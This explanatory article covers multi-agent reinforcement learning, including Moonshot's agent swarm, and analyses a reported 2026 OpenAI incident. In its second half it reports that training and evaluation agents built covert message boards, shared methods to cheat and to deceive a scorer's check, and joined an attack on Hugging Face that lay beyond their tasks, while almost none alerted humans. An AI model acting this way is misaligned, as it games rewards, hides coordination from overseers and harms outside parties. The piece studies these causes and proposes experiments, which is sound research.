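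The algorithm also ignores the gradient from any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. The Kimi team found this clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found clipping essential for independent PPO on StarCraft, but the Kimi team uses it for a different purpose, which is to limit the mismatch between the model being updated and the one that produced the attempts. Using different software for training and generation makes this mismatch worse.

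For open-ended tasks, another model scores the output. Its score is the reward itself, so this reward model is not a critic, which would predict the reward.

### Counting only the slowest subagent

The bonuses disappear by the end of training, but another incentive to delegate remains. The Kimi team limits the length of an attempt by counting critical steps, which measure how long the attempt takes if subagents work in parallel:

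$$C = \sum_{t} \left(m_t + \max_i\, u_{i,t}\right)$$

At each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps and subagent $i$ takes $u_{i,t}$. The count of critical steps, $C$, includes only the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to create three subagents, which then need 20, 30 and 50 steps. The agents take 101 steps in total, but only 51 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask between two subagents that take 25 steps each, $C$ falls to 31. Adding ten more subagents with trivial tasks leaves it at 31.

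The limit encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly and makes some tasks impossible for it to finish alone. It doesn't discourage wasted computation, because it doesn't count the steps of any subagent except the slowest.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot calls the resulting team an agent swarm. The table compares it with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp tests finding obscure facts, and WideSearch tests collecting long lists of information. Moonshot's own Swarm Bench covers web searches, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The WideSearch score is item-level F1, which penalizes missing and incorrect items. All figures are percentages.

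| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from better use of memory. Each subagent keeps its own notes and returns only what the orchestrator needs, so the orchestrator's context fills up more slowly. The single agent's score rose from 60.6% to 74.9% when the Kimi team let it discard its history each time its context filled up. The swarm's lead over this version is only 3.5 points. On Swarm Bench, the lead is 16.7 points, but the Kimi team designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

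The swarm also had more computation. In the BrowseComp test, the main agent could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* launch post. The main results don't include a single agent with the same total number of tokens. For Avalon-M1, such an agent achieved about four fifths of the organization's gain. The main *Kimi K2.5* results also don't include an orchestrator with the same subagents but no PARL training, so they can't separate the effect of learning to delegate from the effect of having subagents.

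The evidence for greater speed is stronger. The single agent needed about 1.8 times a reference time to reach a score of 30% on WideSearch, and more than 7 times to reach 70%. The swarm's time stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times the reference, which made it 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On WideSearch tasks, subagents can search for different items without waiting for one another.

### Agent swarms since K2.5

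Moonshot AI released K2.5 in January 2026 with a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. The company's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* help page lists limits of 300 subagents and over 4,000 tool calls for the April version. If a task reached both limits, each subagent would average about 15 calls in K2.5 and 13 in K2.6. The larger swarm is therefore suited to more subtasks rather than longer ones. The main agent in K2.6 oversees only 15 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

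The swarm now runs on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI introduced in July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot's current help page, *Agent Swarm*, still describes PARL with frozen subagents and a three-part reward. But the page is weak evidence about how Moonshot trained K3, because it repeats most of the K2.6 page word for word, including a claim dating back to K2.5 that the swarm is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

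The BrowseComp results on both help pages also differ from those in the technical report. On the help pages, accuracy rises from 15.9% to 33.3% and critical steps fall by about 40%. The accuracy gain of 17.4 points is close to the technical report's 17.8, but the scores are far lower. Moonshot doesn't explain the difference, which may come from an earlier model or a different test set-up.

### OpenAI trains some agents in teams

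On August 26, 2026, OpenAI described its ordinary multi-agent training while explaining how agents in a security evaluation came to attack Hugging Face. In most training and evaluation settings, OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another. For "some fraction of samples," it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can communicate. It also trains and deploys systems whose agents work on the same task and exchange messages through a collaboration tool.

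OpenAI doesn't give the size of this fraction, and its description fits several kinds of training. OpenAI might update only the agent that delegates, as Moonshot does. The helpers would then never learn to work with that agent, but the algorithm wouldn't have to work out each helper's contribution. Or OpenAI might give every agent the same reward and update them all, as in Avalon-M1. Helpers could then learn specialized roles, but the algorithm would also reinforce useless work in successful attempts. If OpenAI instead rewards each agent for its own part, a helper would get little reward for work that benefits only its teammates.

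Agents can share parameters without sharing a task or reward. If many copies of a model work on separate tasks and all their attempts update that model, anything one copy learns becomes available to the rest. This makes learning faster, but it doesn't give the copies practice in working together.

OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. A team reward alone wouldn't teach this, because it encourages an agent to follow any message that tends to raise the reward, whether or not the sender was authorized to give the instruction. Designers of most cooperative benchmarks didn't need to consider authorization because every message came from a legitimate teammate.

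### DeepSeek's bonus and penalty

Zarov and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty in addition to the team's outcome reward. The bonus would serve much the same purpose as Moonshot's reward for creating subagents, and the penalty would encourage the team to finish quickly.

A model card that appears to be DeepSeek's neither confirms nor contradicts this. It describes the usual sequence of supervised learning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, "without algorithmic modifications." In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each word. According to the card, all the substantive changes were in the data, including automatically generated tasks and environments for agents. DeepSeek could have added a bonus and a penalty to these environments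 without changing the learning algorithm.

DeepSeek may also train without a critic. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek trained its previous model, V4-Flash, by first building a separate specialist for each domain and improving each one with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. Training separate specialists isn't by itself population-based training. DeepSeek's launch note for V4.1-Flash mentions larger-scale reinforcement learning, and if the company kept GRPO, it also trained this model without a critic.

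Unlike the deadline used for Avalon-M1, a latency penalty rewards finishing sooner even when both a single agent and a team would meet the deadline. Suppose an agent needs 100 minutes to do a task alone, while a team gets the same result in 40. With a two-hour deadline, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the team. With a one-hour deadline, only the team finishes. A latency penalty favors the team in both cases, but if it is too large, it also favors agents that stop early with a worse answer. Moonshot's limit on critical steps works more like a deadline.

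### Coordination with fixed weights

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. Agents in a deployed team therefore can't learn from their rewards and have to coordinate through prompts, messages, files and the software that runs them.

Such teams can be very large. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Kimi K2.5* cites a 2025 engineering post in which Anthropic described how it built a multi-agent research system.

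A prompt can replace the label that lets agents with shared weights act differently. In an example from Moonshot AI, subagents review a product launch from the perspectives of a product manager, an investor and a customer success specialist. In another, 20 subagents each rewrite *The Three-Body Problem* in a different literary style. The subagents don't need a diversity bonus because the orchestrator's prompts specify how each should differ.

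Prompts and surrounding software can also change behavior greatly without any training. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during a security evaluation. ChatGPT's system prompt and software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. A change that large could easily move a team across the threshold in a game like the button game.

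The orchestrator's plan serves as the common signal in joint exploration. If the orchestrator tells all the agents to press the button, they don't have to press it at the same moment by chance. Copies of the same model are also likely to interpret the instruction the same way, unlike untrained agents with separate weights.

Shared weights have a disadvantage here too, because copies of one model may make the same error independently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* claims that the swarm's design prevents groupthink. Separate contexts do keep one subagent from copying another's error, but they may not prevent these independent errors.

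Messages can give agents, when they act, some of the information that a centralized critic has. If five agents each follow an instruction to press 90% of the time, the team averages 3.86. If each agent first reports whether it will press, and the orchestrator calls off the attempt unless all five agree, the average rises to 6.31. The higher average assumes that agents keep their word, which some of Avalon-M1's agents failed to do after drawing lots.

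How much the agents can coordinate this way depends on what each one can read. Avalon-M1's agents can read everything their teammates write. Kimi's subagents send only their results to the orchestrator, which saves space in its context. But two subagents editing related parts of a program may not notice a conflict until the orchestrator combines their work.

None of this makes large teams reliable at tasks in which every member must succeed. If 300 subagents each have an independent 99% chance of doing their part correctly, all of them succeed in only about 5% of attempts. In a search for 300 separate items, the same subagents would find 297 on average. Most of Moonshot's published examples are closer to this kind of search, such as finding the leading creators in 100 YouTube niches or collecting more than 200 essays. A 100-page literature review with a different subagent for each chapter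 depends more on the parts fitting together.

Orchestration doesn't replace credit assignment. An orchestrator may detect a useless answer from one subagent and give the task to another, but this doesn't make the model less likely to write such an answer next time. Running several teams and keeping the best result doesn't replace population-based training either, because the losing teams don't copy the winner's weights.

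The biggest difference is that training can make a rare joint success more likely in later attempts, even if it came from a strategy nobody had thought of. A deployed team that discovers such a strategy can use it for the rest of the task, but the next team starts from the same weights. The strategy is passed on only if someone adds it to a prompt or the training data, or if an agent records it in a file that later agents can read.

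## Can agents trained to work alone learn to exploit a reward together?

Suppose five agents work on separate tasks. Each earns a reward only for its own result, no update credits one agent for another's success, and the developer provides no channel for messages. Suppose also that an exploit, a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, works only if all five do their part. As in the button game, the agents will almost never try all the parts at the same time. An agent whose part benefits only the others also has no incentive to keep doing it.

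Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated under similar conditions. OpenAI meant most of them to work alone, but they set up message boards, divided up work and helped one another look for ways to cheat. The first notes date from training, so the case offers some evidence about how a training loop can accidentally link agents.

### From one note to 1,200 agents

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the first request for help came from an agent that couldn't complete its task because it had no access to a protein database. On May 12, it left a note in a storage service for software packages, asking any agent that had the database file to upload it. OpenAI had given its agents a common login for this service, so they could read what others wrote there. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned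 ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) adds that the agents on this message board had different tasks and ran on different models.

Only training changes the weights, so it matters whether this happened in training or in an evaluation. The software developer Willison (2026) concluded that OpenAI's speakers at a conference were describing a training run, because they had mentioned a reward signal. OpenAI later confirmed that it had begun reinforcement learning on several research models in May and June. Many of the training environments were not supposed to allow communication, but the agents found ways to communicate anyway. One of the research models was responsible for most of the activity in July.

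On July 4, heavy use by the agents took down the storage service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July 8 the agents had a new board, which worked through a completely different mechanism.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed study of the July board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, and they had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on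 Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents were in an evaluation, so nothing they did in July could be reinforced. Their readiness to cooperate must have come from earlier training, from their instructions or from what they read on the board.

### The joint work in July earned nothing

The July agents cooperated on a large scale, but they didn't find a reward that required cooperation. Within an hour of the main board's first message, one agent posted a method for working out the answer to any task, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. Submitting answers found this way would have earned a perfect score, according to Wijk and colleagues.

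The agents held back because they had read in a published description of the test that the scorer also checks how an agent obtained its answer. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, and OpenAI says the effort did not raise their scores. The July board is good evidence that separate agents can coordinate, but it can't show that they learned to do so because coordination was rewarded.

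Training in May and June is a better place to look for a joint exploit. One agent may have a file or an answer that another lacks. In an example OpenAI invented to resemble the messages it found, an agent posts its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. If another agent replies, both can gain something that neither could have obtained alone. OpenAI found that in rare cases agents had learned to use improvised channels for such messages, and that training then reinforced the behavior. It doesn't say how much extra reward the agents earned.

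### What changed during training

OpenAI also searched the agents' written reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

The overall rate stayed flat, which suggests that training favored some uses of the channel over others, rather than communication in general. But notes may also have accumulated in storage during the run, which would have given later agents more to find and pass on even if their weights were the same as those of earlier agents. OpenAI's figures don't separate these two effects.

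### What the loop supplied by accident

The storage service let agents contribute to an exploit without acting at the same time. Suppose an exploit needs any five contributions, and each agent contributes 5% of the time. If five agents must all contribute in the same attempt, they succeed once in 3.2 million attempts. If contributions stay in storage, the fifth arrives after 100 individual attempts on average, and every later agent can use the result. An agent also loses very little by leaving a note, unlike when it presses alone in the button game.

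The agents could inherit behavior through stored text as well as through their weights. They copied methods from messages on the board, even those left by agents that had stopped running. Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that agents based on a different model later found the old messages, on July 19, and built on the earlier work. Redwood Research argues that habits could spread through such channels into future models, even if each model mostly pursues short-term goals.

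Shared weights made the notes easy to understand, just as they help agents interpret a shared signal in joint exploration. Copies of one model are also likely to produce the same ideas. The agent that started the main July board did so independently of others that had started one by a different method about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

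With so many attempts, even a rare idea was likely to occur to some agent. If one agent in 10,000 thinks of leaving a message for strangers, there is a 95% chance that at least one in a group of 30,000 will. In ordinary independent learning, such an idea helps only the agent that has it, but here one agent could start a board that everybody could use. Three hours after its first message, the main July board had 53 active agents and almost 1,200 messages.

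Finally, an agent without the official tool for messages could still have learned from OpenAI's multi-agent samples that other agents are worth asking.

Erasing the board in July accidentally tested the first of these factors. It removed the stored notes but left the weights unchanged, and the agents had a new board within a day of restarting, so they didn't need the old notes to begin again. The result doesn't show what in the weights was responsible, because the weights contained the effects of pretraining, delegation and two months of access to earlier boards.

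### Reward, delegation or pretraining?

Wijk and colleagues did not study how training produced the behavior, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. Three main explanations remain, and all may be partly true.

An agent that reads a useful note and then solves its task receives more reward, so training makes reading notes more likely. Training reinforces asking for help in the same way if a reply arrives in time. Cotra thinks the agents' eagerness to join message boards fits this explanation. OpenAI says reinforcement in training probably made the idea of a board more obvious to the July agents. But the reward for reading can't explain why an agent wrote the first note, because there was nothing to read yet.

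It also fails to explain why agents answered. Suppose the algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, and one agent fails but leaves a note. Without the note, two of the other attempts would have succeeded, and the failed attempt would have had an advantage of −0.58. If the note helps three more succeed, that advantage falls to −1.29, so the agent is penalized more because it helped. If the note instead helps agents working on other tasks, the advantage doesn't change.

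Helping can still increase an agent's own reward indirectly, since an agent that shares an answer may get one back. GRPO reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including replies to other agents, but this effect should average out over many attempts because agents that read without replying succeed just as often. Helping could also become more common through generalization, since reading and replying come from the same weights and strengthening one may strengthen the other.

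OpenAI believes the behavior began as generalization from multi-agent training samples, in which doing what a partner asks usually helps. That would explain why agents took orders from strangers in July. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An OpenAI researcher told them that collaborative training might be the reason. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by training a comparable model without the multi-agent samples.

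Pretraining is the third possible source of coordination, because it teaches a language model what a request for help, a deadline or a veto means. Cotra says pretraining gave the agents concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, while reinforcement learning made them pursue goals persistently. On this view, the agents needed no special training to recognize when people would organize.

Pretraining explains how they could cooperate better than why they did. The same text also describes people who keep useful information to themselves or report cheating to the authorities. The agents almost never considered the second option. Wijk and colleagues' search found between three and six transcripts in which an agent thought about alerting humans, and no agent went through with it. (Avalon-M1's agents also reported problems less often as their training went on.)

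Agents mostly looked for help with tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Cotra doubts that the hacking theme was decisive, since the agent that needed the protein database had a biology task. She wanted to test this with other impossible tasks, but OpenAI had shut down the model.

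Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggests another reason why so few agents stayed out of the attack. They were copies of one model with similar prompts, so if one chose to join, most of the others would too. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined in. The agents could also see what the others were doing. One noted that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI found others that refused, so sharing the same weights didn't make every agent join.

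### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments on the board could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Others sent information about the scorer to the board only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Both kinds benefited other agents, and several agents volunteered and ended their own runs this way.

A reward for an agent's own result can't explain this directly. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving its task and gives up that chance to run an experiment that raises the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. Its own expected reward falls by 0.1, while the group's rises by 0.9. Only a team reward would favor the experiment. Patel suggests that earlier training may have given agents a team reward, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it rewards agents that work in teams.

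The sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Coordinators usually recruited agents that had little of their computing budget left. Many volunteers had also seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to an experiment after others urged it to, but before agreeing it wrote that its utility was perhaps already close to zero.

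Other agents hesitated when they had more to lose. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer later planned a more ambitious experiment of this kind. Shortly before submitting, it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%, decided the others would learn little, and called off the experiment. Another agent asked for a two-hour delay and seems to have gone ahead only after a coordinator reminded it of its promise.

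If an agent expects to fail its own task, helping others neither hurts nor improves its result. The agents could have stopped or kept trying to solve their own tasks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that they did not free-ride and were often eager to take on open parts of larger projects. Something must have made them prefer to help when their own results no longer seemed to depend on it. Transfer from teamwork, pretrained ideas about loyalty, or a habit of following instructions could each explain this preference.

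The agents' stated motives were more self-interested than these examples suggest. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
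| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most agents therefore joined at least partly to improve their own score. The numbers are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the model that made those classifications had taken part in the attack.

### Experiments with known rewards

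Laboratory experiments can show what a reward does on its own, because the researchers choose it. The classic example is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which had independent Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each was rewarded only with its own profit and none could send messages, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

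This exploit needs at least two agents. Independent learners with separate rewards can learn to collude, but the sellers that did so met repeatedly, and each earned more by keeping prices high. An agent in July that ended its own run could expect no such benefit.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), by Mathew and colleagues, studied language models that learn to pass hidden information in ordinary-looking text. Optimizing for a reward was enough to produce this behavior, and paraphrasing the messages didn't reliably stop it. This also takes two agents, a sender and a receiver, but the researchers provided the channel, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find one.

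In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a single model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became willing to cooperate with malicious actors, which the training had not rewarded. Some of the agents' willingness to join the July attack could therefore have come from learning to cheat alone. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident.

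Avalon-M1's agents trained on a collective reward but never joined the simulated cyberattack, which is evidence against a simple version of Patel's suggestion. However, Avalon-M1 is a weaker model, and its agents faced a short scripted scenario instead of days of work on an impossible task.

None of these experiments reproduces the most important feature of the OpenAI case, which is that agents with separate tasks and no official channel began to cooperate during training.

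### How to separate the causes

A direct test would train several versions of one model that differ in only one or two respects. Some would train without multi-agent samples, and others without access to notes from other attempts. For the latter, each attempt would need its own private copy of the storage, because attempts that run at the same time could communicate through shared storage even if it were cleared between rounds of training. All versions would then take the same test, with impossible tasks and persistent storage. The table shows how much cooperation each explanation predicts from each version, compared with a model trained as before.

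| Training | If delegation is the main cause | If reward for reading notes is | If pretraining is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multi-agent samples | Much less | About the same | About the same |
| Private storage | About the same | Much less | About the same |
| Both changes | Much less | Much less | About the same |

If cooperation needs both delegation training and rewarded notes, removing either one should reduce it a lot. Testing the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning would be less informative, because the model might fail to cooperate simply by giving up early.

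Researchers should measure starting a message board separately from joining one. If one agent in 10,000 starts a board unprompted, a test with 1,000 agents has only about a 10% chance of observing it. Joining is much easier to measure, since researchers can plant a few notes for agents to find. They could also vary who appears to have written the notes. If agents help copies of their own model but not others, then shared weights affect whether agents choose to help, not just whether they understand the messages.

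Researchers could study sacrifice by telling agents how likely they are to succeed and letting them help others in ways that set back their own task. Agents that help even when they have a 50% chance of success show a stronger preference for helping than agents that help only when their chance is close to zero, since the latter give up something they already consider worthless. Researchers could then test whether the preference comes from sharing a reward by training one version with a team reward in its multi-agent samples and another with a separate reward for each agent's part.

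OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, so outside researchers would have to run these tests on other models. The company's fixes are unlikely to reveal the cause because it is making them all at about the same time. It is restricting network access, expanding its monitoring, rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and changing its multi-agent training. If its next models stop leaving one another notes, any of these changes could be the reason.
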